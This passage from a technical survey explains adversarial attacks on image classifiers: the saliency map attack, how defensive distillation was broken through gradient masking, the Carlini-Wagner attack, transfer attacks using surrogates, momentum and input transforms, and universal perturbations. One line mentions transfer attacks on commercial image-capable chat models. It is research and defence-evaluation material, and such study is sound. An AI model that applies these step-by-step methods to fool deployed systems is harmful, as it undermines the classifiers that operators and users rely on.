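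The sign step and the projected steps end at the same corner because a linear classifier has the same gradient everywhere. They can end at different points when the gradient varies. Suppose the weight on the second pixel switches from 0.7 to −0.7 when that pixel drops below 0.45. The single step still moves to (0.4, 0.4), but lowering the second pixel from 0.5 to 0.45 reduces the score, and lowering it from 0.45 to 0.4 raises the score by the same amount. The final score is 0.01, and the label is still "fake".

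Two steps of 0.04 from the original image reach (0.46, 0.46) and then (0.42, 0.42), where the score is 0.044. The attacker recomputes the gradient there and finds that the second weight has changed sign, so the third step raises the second pixel. After clipping, that step reaches (0.40, 0.46), where the score is −0.018. The attack therefore succeeds within the budget that was too small for the single step.

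### Changing only a few pixels

In the linear version of the example, the attacker could also leave the second pixel alone and lower the first by a little over 0.104, which gives an ℓ0 norm of 1. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings*, developed the Jacobian saliency map attack to keep this norm small. The Jacobian is the table of slopes of every output with respect to every input. For a target class t, the attack gives pixel i a saliency of

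S(i) = (∂Fₜ/∂xᵢ) × |Σⱼ≠ₜ ∂Fⱼ/∂xᵢ|

where Fⱼ is the network's output for class j. The saliency is set to zero if brightening the pixel would lower the target's output or raise the total of the others.

Few pixels meet both conditions by themselves, so the attack scores them in pairs. Suppose brightening one pixel raises the target at a rate of 5 and the other classes at 0.1, while brightening a second lowers the target at 0.5 and the others at 6. Neither pixel meets both conditions alone, but together they raise the target at 4.5 and lower the others at 5.9. The attack sets the best pair to full brightness, recomputes the Jacobian and repeats until the classifier outputs the target label or the attack has changed 112 of an MNIST digit's 784 pixels.

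Papernot and colleagues tried to turn 30,000 MNIST digits into each of the nine wrong classes. They succeeded in 97.1% of the 270,000 attempts, and the successful attempts changed 32 pixels on average. The digits 1 and 7 were the hardest to produce, which makes sense because the attack could only add ink. A version that only removed ink succeeded in 64.7% of attempts.

The changes are visible as bright specks, but people can usually still read the digit. Participants in an online study correctly named about 90% of digits with up to 14.29% of their pixels changed, compared with 95.3% of unaltered digits. When more pixels were changed, they named 71% correctly.

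Searching over pairs takes a lot of computation on large images. An MNIST digit has about 307,000 pairs of pixels, while an input to Inception v3 has about 36 billion pairs of values. Carlini and Wagner therefore could not run the attack on ImageNet, and its success rate fell sharply when they searched over single pixels instead.

### Defensive distillation

The saliency map attack soon became the test for a defence by some of the same researchers. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*, adapted distillation, a method for training a small network to copy the output probabilities of a large one. Their version, defensive distillation, uses two networks of the same size and a softmax with a temperature T:

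pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

Here zᵢ is the logit for class i. T = 1 gives the ordinary softmax, and a high temperature evens out the probabilities. At T = 100, logits of 2, 1 and 0 give 0.337, 0.333 and 0.330. The defender trains the first network at a high temperature and records its probabilities for every training image. The defender then trains the second network to reproduce these probabilities at the same temperature, and sets the second network's temperature to 1 before using it.

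The idea was that probabilities contain more information than a single correct label, such as how much a badly written 7 looks like a 1. A network trained on these probabilities might fit the training images less tightly and respond less sharply to small changes.

At T = 100, distillation cut the success rate of the saliency map attack from 95.89% to 0.45% on MNIST and from 87.89% to 5.11% on CIFAR-10, with little loss of accuracy on clean images. The gradients almost vanished, with an average size below 10⁻⁴⁰ for 7,908 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, compared with 8 images without distillation. Papernot and colleagues took this as a sign that the network had become smoother. They also expected the defence to hold up against attackers who knew about it, because they considered the existing attacks close to optimal for any network.

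### Why the attacks failed on distilled networks

Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, found a different reason for the tiny gradients. During training, the softmax divides the logits by T, so the network learns to make them about T times larger. When the temperature is set back to 1, the logits are no longer scaled down. The sum of their absolute values averaged 5.8 on an ordinary MNIST network and 482 on one distilled at T = 100.

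Logits that large make the softmax output almost exactly 1 for one class and 0 for the rest. If the logits 2, 1 and 0 grow to 200, 100 and 0, the second class has a probability of about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴. In 32-bit arithmetic, the probability of the first class then rounds to exactly 1. The cross-entropy loss and its gradient are both 0, even though the decision boundary may be close. L-BFGS, DeepFool and the fast gradient sign method all stopped working for this reason.

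The saliency map attack failed against distillation for different reasons, depending on which outputs it used. The original attack used gradients of the logits, but Papernot and colleagues confirmed to Carlini and Wagner that they had switched to softmax outputs when testing distillation, so the gradients vanished there too. The logit version failed because it treats every change in a logit as equally important. Raising a logit from −100 to −90 barely affects the probabilities, yet it may lead the attack to reject a useful pixel. Distillation enlarges the logits, which makes such mistakes more common.

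Carlini and Wagner repaired the attack by dividing the logits by T before the softmax and taking slopes of the resulting probabilities. They also replaced the product in the saliency formula with a difference, which let them search single pixels instead of pairs. The attack then reached its target on 96.4% of digits, changing 36.4 pixels on average. On an ordinary network, it succeeded 86% of the time and changed 45 pixels. The distilled network was, if anything, easier to attack, although they had tuned the attack for distilled networks.

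The fast gradient sign method still did badly on distilled networks after the same division by T, and Carlini and Wagner reported that they did not know why.

The 2018 survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* classifies defensive distillation as a form of gradient masking, which deprives the attacker of useful gradients without removing the adversarial examples. The neural networks that scored PDF files in 2013 had seemed robust for a similar reason.

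### The Carlini and Wagner attack

In their longer 2016 paper, Carlini and Wagner built a new attack that needs no repair for distilled networks. Like Szegedy and colleagues, they minimised the size of the change plus a term that rewards the target label t:

minimise ‖δ‖ + c·f(x + δ) subject to x + δ ∈ [0, 1]ⁿ

They tested seven choices of f, each designed to be zero or less exactly when the network outputs t.

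The loss functions based on softmax probabilities guided the search poorly. When Carlini and Wagner moved in a straight line from an image to its adversarial example, the target's logit rose almost linearly, so its probability followed an S-shaped curve. With two classes and the target's logit 10 below the other, raising it by 1 increases the target's probability by only 0.00008. When the logits are equal, the same rise adds 0.23. A value of c large enough to get the search moving at the start is therefore thousands of times too large near the boundary, where the search keeps raising the target's probability without keeping the change small. One loss of this kind needed an average c of about a million, and with the pixel constraint they finally adopted, it failed on 45% of randomly chosen targets on MNIST.

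They gave the same explanation for cross-entropy, the usual choice at the time, but it fits less well there. In a targeted attack, the logarithm cancels most of the flatness at the start, and cross-entropy succeeded every time in their tests, though its perturbations were about 25% longer than those from the best loss. In an untargeted attack, cross-entropy does start flat, because its slope shrinks with 1 minus the probability of the correct class, so a very confident network gives almost no gradient.

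The best choice skips the softmax and compares logits directly:

f(x′) = max( max{Zᵢ(x′) : i ≠ t} − Zₜ(x′), −κ )

Zᵢ is the logit for class i. With logits of 2, 1 and 0 and the third class as the target, f is 2, the gap between the highest logit and the target's. It falls as the gap narrows and reaches 0 when the two are equal. The confidence parameter κ sets how far past this boundary the search is pushed. With κ = 0, going further doesn't reduce f. With κ = 20, the search continues until the target's logit is 20 above the next highest, which takes a larger change to the image but makes the mistake more likely to carry over to another network. If distillation multiplies every logit by 100, f also grows by a factor of about 100, and the attacker can compensate with a smaller c.

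The attack must also keep every pixel value between 0 and 1. Clipping after each step interferes with optimisers that carry momentum from one step to the next. Carlini and Wagner instead wrote each value of the attacked image in terms of a new variable u:

x + δ = ½(tanh(u) + 1)

Because tanh always lies between −1 and 1, ½(tanh(u) + 1) is a valid pixel value for any u. A u of 0 gives 0.5, and a u of 2 gives 0.98. The ℓ2 attack then minimises ‖½(tanh(u) + 1) − x‖₂² + c·f(½(tanh(u) + 1)) over u, with no further constraint. It uses Adam, an optimiser that adapts the step size for each variable. The change of variable mattered much less than the loss. On MNIST with random targets, the mean ℓ2 norm was 3.47 with tanh and 3.41 with clipping after each step.

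The attacker uses binary search to find the smallest c that works, lowering c after each success and raising it after each failure. On MNIST, the attack rarely worked with c below 0.1 and always worked above 1, but larger values led to larger changes. When comparing losses, Carlini and Wagner used 20 values of c with 10,000 steps for each, or 200,000 steps per attack. The attacker can also start from several random points near the image. The last step is to round the pixel values to whole numbers from 0 to 255. If rounding undoes the attack, the attacker restores it by searching over single-pixel changes.

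The other two norms need extra work. The ℓ0 norm has no useful slope, so the attacker first runs the ℓ2 attack on all the pixels and finds the one whose change contributes least to lowering f. The attacker restores that pixel to its original value, forbids further changes to it and runs the ℓ2 attack again on the rest. The attacker repeats these steps until the attack fails, then uses the last successful result. The saliency map attack instead starts with no changed pixels and adds them.

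The gradient of the ℓ∞ norm acts only on the largest change. If one pixel has changed by 0.50 and another by 0.49, the optimiser reduces the first while the second grows past it, then reduces the second while the first grows again. Carlini and Wagner replaced the norm with a penalty on every change above a limit τ. Whenever all the changes fit under the limit, they reduced τ by 10% and ran the attack again.

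### Results on ordinary and distilled networks

The table gives the average size of the change when Carlini and Wagner picked targets at random. Every attack listed always reached its target. The earlier attacks are the saliency map attack for ℓ0 and the basic iterative method for ℓ∞. DeepFool has no targeted version to compare.

| Norm and data | Best earlier attack, ordinary network | Carlini and Wagner, ordinary network | Carlini and Wagner, distilled network |
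|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ0, MNIST | 45 | 16 | 19 |
| ℓ0, CIFAR-10 | 58 | 13 | 15 |
| ℓ2, MNIST | – | 1.76 | 2.2 |
| ℓ2, CIFAR-10 | – | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| ℓ∞, MNIST | 0.19 | 0.16 | 0.18 |
| ℓ∞, CIFAR-10 | 0.014 | 0.013 | 0.023 |

Carlini and Wagner's ℓ2 changes were also smaller than DeepFool's when any wrong label would do, at 0.17 compared with 0.85 on CIFAR-10 and 0.32 compared with 0.91 on ImageNet. Their advantage in ℓ∞ was slight on small images, and the basic iterative method found smaller changes on CIFAR-10 for the easiest target. On ImageNet, with random targets, their attack needed a change of 0.006 and the basic iterative method needed 0.01. The fast gradient sign method reached its target on only 2% of those images.

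Carlini and Wagner concluded that distillation provides only marginal protection. Their MNIST results support this better than their CIFAR-10 results, where distillation made the ℓ2 and ℓ∞ changes needed to fool the network almost 80% larger. But the ℓ∞ change on CIFAR-10 was still only 0.023, or about 6 steps on the 255-step pixel scale, and the attack never failed. They also trained MNIST networks at temperatures from 1 to 100 and found almost no correlation (−0.05) between temperature and the size of the change needed. Earlier results with the saliency map attack had suggested that higher temperatures gave steadily better protection.

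Carlini and Wagner broke defensive distillation a second time without using the distilled network's gradients. They made adversarial examples on an ordinary network, with the confidence parameter κ set to 40, and all of them fooled the distilled network.

### Cost, and which attacks became standard

| Attack | Norm | What it looks for | Work per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign | ℓ∞ | High loss within a budget | 1 step |
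| Basic iterative | ℓ∞ | High loss within a budget | 10 steps at ε = 8/255 |
| Projected gradient descent | Usually ℓ∞ or ℓ2 | High loss within a budget | 7 to 100 steps per start in Mądry and colleagues' tests |
| DeepFool | Usually ℓ2 | Nearest wrong label | Usually under 3 rounds, with a gradient for each class |
| Saliency map | ℓ0 | Few changed pixels, chosen label | Up to 56 rounds on MNIST, each with a search over pairs |
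| Carlini and Wagner | ℓ0, ℓ2 or ℓ∞ | Smallest change, chosen label | Up to 200,000 steps in the comparison of losses |

Carlini and Wagner estimated that their ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks were typically 10 to 100 times slower than earlier ones. None of the attacks took more than a few minutes per image, so the difference hardly matters to someone attacking a single photograph. It is a much bigger problem for adversarial training, which needs new adversarial examples for every batch of images.

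Projected gradient descent became the usual choice for attacks with a fixed budget. It needs little enough computation to use in training, and an attacker can make it stronger by adding steps or random starts. Mądry and colleagues compared attacks on a CIFAR-10 network that they had trained against projected gradient descent with a budget of 8/255. The network's accuracy was 87.3% on clean images, 56.1% after a single sign step, 50.0% after 7 projected steps and 45.8% after 20. It was 46.8% after 30 projected steps with Carlini and Wagner's loss in place of cross-entropy. No other attack in the comparison lowered accuracy more than projected gradient descent did, even though the network had been trained to resist it.

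*Adaptive Modeling Against Adversarial Attacks* (2021) describes projected gradient descent as widely used for evaluating defences, on the grounds that a model robust to it should be robust to every first-order attack. Defensive distillation shows the risk in that reasoning. Projected gradient descent with cross-entropy depends on gradients that vanish on a distilled network. It would therefore stall there too, and the defender could mistake this for robustness. Carlini and Wagner's logit loss avoids this failure, which is a good reason to try both losses. AutoAttack, a later standard test, combines several attacks.

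The Carlini and Wagner attack remained useful for measuring how far each image is from a chosen wrong label, and its loss works just as well in other attacks. *The Space of Adversarial Strategies* (2022) treats attacks as combinations of interchangeable parts, such as a loss, a norm and a saliency map. It expresses DeepFool's choice of direction as a saliency map.

Published rankings of these attacks depend heavily on how each researcher set them up. Papers introducing new attacks had used different settings and allowed different amounts of computation, so *AttackBench* (2024) compared more than 100 implementations of gradient attacks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet models under the same rules. Very few outperformed the rest, and programming problems kept many from finding better solutions or running at all.

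## 2016 to 2026: attacks built on one model and used on another

An attacker without the target's weights can still use the gradient attacks of 2015 to 2017 by running them on another model, called a surrogate, and sending the resulting images to the target. These transfer attacks often fail. According to *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (2018), from a few percent to almost all adversarial examples may transfer, depending on the surrogate, the target and the data. Researchers have raised that share by training better surrogates, attacking several surrogates at once and changing the attack.

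### Training a surrogate from the target's answers

An attacker who trains a surrogate on their own data relies partly on luck, as *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (2018) puts it. Training the surrogate to imitate the target gives the attacker more control. Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, did this using only the labels the target returned:

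1. Collect a small set of typical images.
2. Ask the target to label them.
3. Train the surrogate on the images and labels.
4. From each image x, make a new one, x + λ·sign(∇ₓF_c(x)), where F_c is the surrogate's output for the label c that the target gave.
5. Add the new images to the set and return to step 2.

The formula moves each image in a direction that quickly changes the surrogate's output. The target's labels for the moved images help the surrogate learn where the target's decision boundaries lie. Adding random noise to the images instead did not work. The set doubles every round, so 100 images become 6,400 after six rounds.

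The target was a digit classifier that MetaMind, an online service, had trained on MNIST. A surrogate whose training started from 150 MNIST digits reached 81% accuracy, and the target misclassified 84.24% of the adversarial examples made with it. The team trained another surrogate starting from 100 digits they drew with a laptop trackpad. It was 67% accurate, and the target misclassified 78.72% of its adversarial examples. Both attacks used the fast gradient sign method with ε = 0.3, a plainly visible change.

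Papernot and colleagues tested nine surrogate architectures on MNIST. Transfer ranged from 43% to 76%, and its correlation with surrogate accuracy works out at about 0.88, which suggests that attacks built on more accurate surrogates transfer better. The best surrogate had the same architecture as the target. However, they concluded from a similar test on traffic signs that a surrogate's accuracy has no strong connection with transfer.

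### Transfer between kinds of model

The surrogate can be a different kind of model from the target. In *Transferability in Machine Learning*, Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016) tested neural networks, logistic regression, SVMs, decision trees and nearest-neighbour classifiers on MNIST. Logistic regression applies a softmax to weighted sums of the pixels, while a nearest-neighbour classifier uses the labels of the most similar training images.

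An SVM misclassified 91.43% of the adversarial examples made on logistic regression, and a decision tree misclassified 87.42%. The neural network was the hardest to fool, misclassifying between 0.82% and 38.27% depending on which model the examples were made on. These rates are not directly comparable, because the perturbations made on the decision tree were less than a tenth the size of the others. A majority vote of all five models gave limited protection, with error rates of up to 44.14%.

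The team then uploaded MNIST to machine-learning services run by Amazon and Google, which trained classifiers on it automatically. After querying each classifier 800 times, the team trained logistic regression surrogates whose adversarial examples fooled Amazon's classifier 96.19% of the time and Google's 88.94%. Amazon's service also used logistic regression, which probably helped the attack. A neural network surrogate fooled Amazon's classifier 87.44% of the time with 800 queries and 96.78% with 6,400.

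These rates are high for so few queries, but the classifier had to tell apart only ten digits, and the attack was allowed to make large changes to each image. Photographs with a thousand possible labels are a harder test.

### Why a chosen label rarely transfers

In *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* (2016), Liu, Chen and colleagues tested whether images made to fool one network also fooled others. They used 100 ImageNet photographs and five networks (three ResNets of different depths, VGG-16 and GoogLeNet). Untargeted attacks built on one network fooled another between 61% and 95% of the time. The root-mean-square change was about 23 steps on the 0-to-255 scale, more than an ℓ∞ budget of 16 would allow. Much smaller changes did not transfer well.

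Targeted attacks produced the chosen label every time on the surrogate they were built on, but at most 4% of the time on any other network.

Liu and colleagues altered a photograph of an anemone fish along two directions, VGG-16's gradient and a random one, and compared how five networks labelled the resulting plane of images. In all five, the region with the correct label was limited to the area around the original image and had nearly the same outline, so an attack that leaves this region on one network tends to leave it on the others. Further out, the networks disagreed about which wrong label to give. At most 21 of the 1,000 labels appeared in the plane, so changes within it could not produce most of the labels an attacker might target.

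VGG-16 also had a small hole inside the correct region where it gave a wrong label and the other networks did not. An attack that looks for the smallest change may stop there, and the result will not transfer to the other networks.

### Attacking several surrogates at once

If one image fools several networks, it is less likely to depend on a peculiarity of any one of them. Liu and colleagues therefore attacked four of their networks together and kept the fifth as the target. With Jᵢ(x′)ₜ for the probability that network i gives the chosen label t, and weights αᵢ that add up to 1, the attack is:

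minimise −log(Σᵢ αᵢ Jᵢ(x′)ₜ) + λ·d(x, x′)

The second term penalises distance from the original image, but the researchers set its weight, λ, to 0 and limited the change through the optimiser's settings. The chosen label now transferred to the fifth network 38% to 46% of the time when that network was a ResNet, 24% when it was VGG-16 and 11% when it was GoogLeNet. These images had a larger root-mean-square change, about 30. In the untargeted version, a change of about 17 fooled the fifth network at least 94% of the time.

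The targeted attack did not always fool the four surrogates themselves, and the formula helps explain why. If three of the four give the target label a probability near 1, the average is at least about 0.75 and the loss is at most about 0.29, so the attack gains little by fooling the fourth. Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017), in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*, instead averaged the logits and computed one cross-entropy loss from the result. In their untargeted tests with three surrogates and Inception v3 as the target model, averaging logits gave 87.9% success, compared with 83.3% for averaging probabilities and 81.9% for averaging losses.

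Liu and colleagues also sent their targeted images to Clarifai, a commercial image-labelling service whose model, training data and list of labels they did not know. Of the images made on VGG-16 alone, 57% received labels unrelated to the real subject, and 2% received labels close to the target label. For images made on four networks, the figures were 76% and 18%. One photograph of a rosehip, altered so that the surrogates would classify it as a Buddhist stupa, received the labels "Buddha", "gold" and "temple". The researchers judged by eye whether labels were related, so the percentages are approximate.

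### Momentum

When an attacker has only one surrogate, the basic iterative method fools that surrogate more often than a single sign step does, but its images transfer less often. Dong and colleagues compared this with a model that fits its training data too closely and then does badly on new data. In their comparison, the image corresponds to the model, the surrogate to the training data, and the target to the new data. Transfer from the basic iterative method gradually fell as they increased the number of steps from 1 to 10.

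Their remedy was momentum, which carries part of each gradient forward to later steps:

gₖ₊₁ = μ·gₖ + ∇ₓL(θ, xₖ, y) / ‖∇ₓL(θ, xₖ, y)‖₁

xₖ₊₁ = clip(xₖ + α·sign(gₖ₊₁))

Dividing each gradient by its ℓ1 norm (the sum of the absolute slopes) stops one step with a steep gradient from outweighing the rest. The constant μ sets how much of the earlier gradients to keep at each step. The attack transferred best with μ near 1. At μ = 1, it adds up all the gradients so far.

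Suppose the slopes for one pixel value over three steps are in the proportion 3, −1 and 2. The basic iterative method moves the value up, down and up again. With momentum (μ = 1), the attack uses the running totals 3, 2 and 4, so the value moves up every time. A brief reversal may reflect a small irregularity in the surrogate, and momentum keeps the attack from following it.

Adversarial images made on Inception v3 fooled Inception v4 22.8% of the time with the basic iterative method and 48.8% with momentum, while success on the surrogate, Inception v3, stayed at 100%. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that part of the gain may come from larger perturbations, because pixels that keep moving in one direction end up further from their original values. This increases the perturbation's ℓ2 norm even though the ℓ∞ limit is the same.

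Momentum and averaged logits won both attack contests at the 2017 NIPS machine-learning conference.

### Random resizing and padding

People who train image classifiers often resize or crop the training images at random so that the model does not memorise them. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Improving Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Input Diversity*, applied the same idea to the attack. At each step, with probability p, the attacker enlarges the current image to a random size, pads it with zeros in a random position and computes the gradient through that transformation T:

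xₖ₊₁ = clip(xₖ + α·sign(∇ₓL(θ, T(xₖ; p), y)))

The experiments set p, the probability of resizing and padding the image at each step, to 0.5. A 299-pixel image was resized to between 299 and 329 pixels, then padded to 330. Gradients from these altered images do little to strengthen a perturbation that works only when every pixel lines up with the surrogate's filters. Setting p to 1 increases transfer further but lowers success on the surrogate, because the attack never computes gradients on the image at its original size.

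Xie and colleagues compared the methods under the same conditions, with Inception v3 as the surrogate and a budget of 15/255. The table gives the percentage of images that fooled each network. The last column shows results for an Inception v3 trained partly on adversarial examples made on other networks.

| Attack | Surrogate | Inception v4 | ResNet-152 | Adversarially trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
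| Fast gradient sign | 64.6 | 23.5 | 21.7 | 8.0 |
| Basic iterative | 99.9 | 14.8 | 8.9 | 3.3 |
| With resizing and padding | 99.9 | 35.5 | 21.4 | 5.5 |
| With momentum | 99.9 | 36.6 | 27.5 | 8.9 |
| With both | 99.9 | 63.9 | 47.9 | 14.3 |

The two changes help more together than either does alone, but the adversarially trained network still resisted most of the images.

### Averaging over shifted images

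Dong, Pang and colleagues (2019), in *Evading Defenses to Transferable Adversarial Examples by Translation-Invariant Attacks*, looked for a reason why defended networks resisted. They found that ordinary networks base their decisions on similar parts of a picture, while defended ones often use other parts. To make a perturbation depend less on exact position, they optimised it over many shifted copies of the image:

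maximise Σᵢⱼ wᵢⱼ L(θ, Tᵢⱼ(x′), y) subject to ‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ ε

Tᵢⱼ shifts the image by i pixels along one axis and j along the other, and wᵢⱼ gives larger shifts less weight. Shifts of up to 7 pixels each way require 225 gradients at every step, but Dong and colleagues found a way to use only one.

The gradient for a shifted copy, moved back into place, shows how to change the original image. Convolutional networks respond in much the same way when an object moves by a few pixels, so the gradient at the shifted copy is close to the gradient at the original. The attacker can therefore compute the original gradient once, shift it in all 225 ways and take the weighted average. That is the same as blurring the gradient with a grid of weights W:

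xₖ₊₁ = clip(xₖ + α·sign(W ∗ ∇ₓL(θ, xₖ, y)))

Suppose three neighbouring pixels in a row have slopes of 4, −2 and 6, and the blur uses weights of ¼, ½ and ¼. The blurred slope at the middle pixel is 1 − 1 + 1.5 = 1.5. The middle pixel therefore moves up with its neighbours instead of down, which makes the perturbation smoother.

An attack that combined momentum with resizing and padding fooled eight defended systems 62% of the time on average, using four ordinary networks as surrogates and a perturbation budget of 16/255. Blurring the gradient raised the average to 82%. The rate against JPEG compression rose only from 82.5% to 83.4%, so nearly all the improvement came on the other defences.

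Later methods vary the same techniques. *Boosting the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks with Global Momentum Initialization* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2022) describes two of them. The Nesterov version of momentum computes the gradient a little ahead of the current image, and the scale-invariant method averages gradients over darker copies of the image, with pixel values divided by 2, 4, 8 and so on.

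### Attacking intermediate features

The attacks above all work through the surrogate's final output, which depends on its particular list of classes. An attacker can instead disturb the activations hₗ of a layer l in the middle of the network:

maximise ‖hₗ(x + δ) − hₗ(x)‖₂ subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

Early and middle layers respond to edges, textures and simple parts, and networks trained for different tasks may share these features. The attack needs no label, so the surrogate and target can have different classes.

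*Beyond ImageNet Attack* (2022) used this idea to train a network that generates perturbations, with ImageNet classifiers as surrogates, and tested it on classifiers for other tasks. With four surrogates and a perturbation budget of 10/255, accuracy under attack was 29% for a classifier of bird species, 37% for aircraft and 46% for cars. A classifier of house numbers still got 86% right, so the attack lowered its accuracy by at most 14 percentage points. The attack may have been weaker there because digits in street photographs have less in common with ImageNet's animals and objects than birds, aircraft and cars do.

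### Similar boundaries, different gradients

Goodfellow and colleagues suggested in 2014 that perturbations transfer because different models learn similar weights. This has some support on small problems. Papernot and colleagues found that the gradients of their MNIST surrogates correlated with the target model's. But on ImageNet, Liu and colleagues found that the gradients of different networks were almost at right angles to each other, even though the boundaries around the correct label matched closely in the planes they plotted.

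The two findings are compatible. In a space of 150,528 dimensions, the cosine of the angle between two random directions is typically about 0.0026. A cosine of 0.03 would look like zero in a table, but it is more than ten times the typical random value, and an attack adds up many small effects. A gradient also describes only the first small step, and the attacks that transferred went much further.

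Matching boundaries describe what happens without explaining why separately trained networks put their boundaries in the same places.

### Training on mislabelled adversarial images

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, proposed that the cause lies in the data. They define a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number. With two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if it tends to agree with the label:

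E[y·f(x)] > 0

It is robustly useful if it still does so after the worst perturbation the attacker may make:

E[min over δ of y·f(x + δ)] > 0

A non-robust feature helps predict the label, but an attacker can erase or add it with a tiny change to the image. An example might be a faint texture that occurs more often in pictures of cats. Training rewards anything that predicts the label, so a network learns such features along with ears and tails. Networks trained on similar data learn many of the same non-robust features, and a perturbation that changes them fools all of these networks.

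Their main experiment tested whether these features are real patterns in the data:

1. Take a training image, such as a dog, and choose another class, such as "cat".
2. Perturb the image slightly until an ordinary network labels it "cat".
3. Store it with the label "cat", although people still see a dog.
4. Do this for the whole training set and train a new network on the result.
5. Test the new network on ordinary, correctly labelled images.

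If adversarial perturbations were meaningless quirks of the first network, the new network should learn nothing useful from them. The researchers chose each new label at random in one version of the experiment and used a fixed rule in the other, such as relabeling all dogs as cats. The table shows accuracy on ordinary test images.

| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet (a few broad classes) |
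|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed, random new labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed, fixed new labels | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The fixed-rule result is more striking, despite the lower numbers, because everything a person can see in that training set points to the wrong class. A network that learned only the visible shapes would classify every ordinary dog as a cat and score close to zero, whereas guessing would give 10% on CIFAR-10.

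Ilyas and colleagues then linked this to transfer. They used a ResNet-50 to make a fixed-rule training set, then trained five other architectures on that set. ResNet-50's adversarial examples more often fooled the architectures that scored higher on ordinary test images. With only five architectures, this result is only suggestive, but it is what one would expect if the models shared non-robust features.

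### The published replies

The online journal *Distill* published several replies. In one of them, *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh (2019) suggested that the perturbations might carry faint traces of ordinary visible features. He estimated that they could account for at least 23.5 percentage points of the 88% accuracy in the random-label experiment. This weakens the random-label result considerably, but the objection is harder to apply to the fixed-rule version, where the original visible features consistently mislead the network.

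Goh's *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, also from 2019, examined the definition of a useful non-robust feature. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that the definition would include a mixture of a useful robust feature and a useless fragile one, but they answer that networks trained on such mixtures would not have done well on the ordinary test images.

In *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, Nakkiran (2019) constructed adversarial examples that do not transfer to other models and from which a new network learns nothing useful. Some adversarial examples are therefore faults of a particular model. Ilyas and colleagues had not ruled this out, and they noted that the examples fit their account of transfer, since perturbations that avoid features shared between models should not transfer. They added in *Discussion and Author Responses* that a useful non-robust feature may exist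 in the data even if some architectures do not learn it.

Later work has questioned what the features are. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) argues that many are small parts of things people can see, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers, rather than hidden artefacts of the dataset. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) argues that the features are useful only to networks trained to predict class labels.

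*Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) distinguishes adversarial examples that use non-robust features from "adversarial bugs", which exploit blind spots in one set of weights. The hole in VGG-16 looks like one of these bugs. The distinction also helps explain why momentum, resizing, shifting and multiple surrogates improve transfer. They make it harder for an attack to succeed through a single model's blind spot, so it has to rely on patterns that models share.

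### Results since 2022

Reported success rates have continued to rise. Wang and colleagues take several large trial steps to build up momentum, then return to the original image and begin the real attack with that momentum. They report an average success rate of 95.4% against defended image classifiers and also used the method on video classifiers. *Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation with a Momentum-based Adaptive Matrix* (2025) uses accumulated gradients to adapt the perturbation. It reports that this raised average transfer for both the momentum attack and a recent method called NCS, compared with the standard version of each. It describes its NCS version as the most transferable optimisation-based attack so far, but that ranking relies partly on comparisons in an earlier paper.

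Rankings across papers are unreliable because the settings differ. The momentum attack built on Inception v3 and used on the same adversarially trained Inception v3 succeeded 15.1% of the time in the 2017 momentum paper, 8.9% in Xie and colleagues' tests and 20.5% in the 2019 paper on shifted images. Xie and colleagues used a slightly smaller budget and a different step size, and the three teams used different test photographs. The highest figure is more than twice the lowest for nominally the same attack and target, a larger gap than many new methods claim as an improvement. The 95.4% and 82% from 2019 are not directly comparable either.

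Attackers now also use transfer attacks against chat models that accept images, including commercial ones whose weights are secret. The 2026 study *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* attacked such models this way, with success that varied widely between commercial models.

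## 2016 to 2018: one pattern for many images, and patterns that survive printing and compression

Transfer attacks don't require the target's weights, but they still require a new perturbation for every image. Most are also designed for cases where the perturbed pixels reach the classifier unchanged. Between 2016 and 2018, researchers found perturbations that each work on most images, and others that still work after someone prints, photographs or compresses the picture.

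### One perturbation for most images

Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, looked for a single δ within a budget ε that changes the label of most images. Their algorithm builds it up from DeepFool steps:

1. Start with δ = 0.
2. Take an image x from a training set. If adding δ already changes its label, move on to the next image.
3. Otherwise, use DeepFool to find the smallest extra change that takes x + δ across a boundary, and add that change to δ.
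4. If δ is now over the budget, project it back.
5. Keep going through the images until δ changes the labels of a chosen share of them.

A change that works for one image can undo the effect on an earlier one, so the algorithm may need several passes.

The team computed one perturbation for each of six ImageNet networks, using 10,000 training images and an ℓ∞ budget of 10 on the 0-to-255 scale. They added each one to 50,000 other images. The table gives the fooling rate, the percentage of images whose label changed. The last column gives the lowest and highest rates when they used the same perturbation on the other five networks.

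| Network used to compute δ | Same network | Other networks |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-F | 93.7 | 42.1 to 71.8 |
| CaffeNet | 93.3 | 39.9 to 74.0 |
| ResNet-152 | 84.0 | 45.5 to 50.5 |
| GoogLeNet | 78.9 | 39.2 to 46.2 |
| VGG-16 | 78.3 | 55.8 to 73.1 |
| VGG-19 | 77.8 | 53.6 to 73.5 |

The fooling rate somewhat overstates the damage, because it includes images that went from one wrong label to another. Even so, an attacker could compute one of these patterns once and add it to any new image. The algorithm also needs little data. With 500 training images, fewer than one per ImageNet class, it produced a pattern that changed GoogLeNet's labels for more than 30% of new images.

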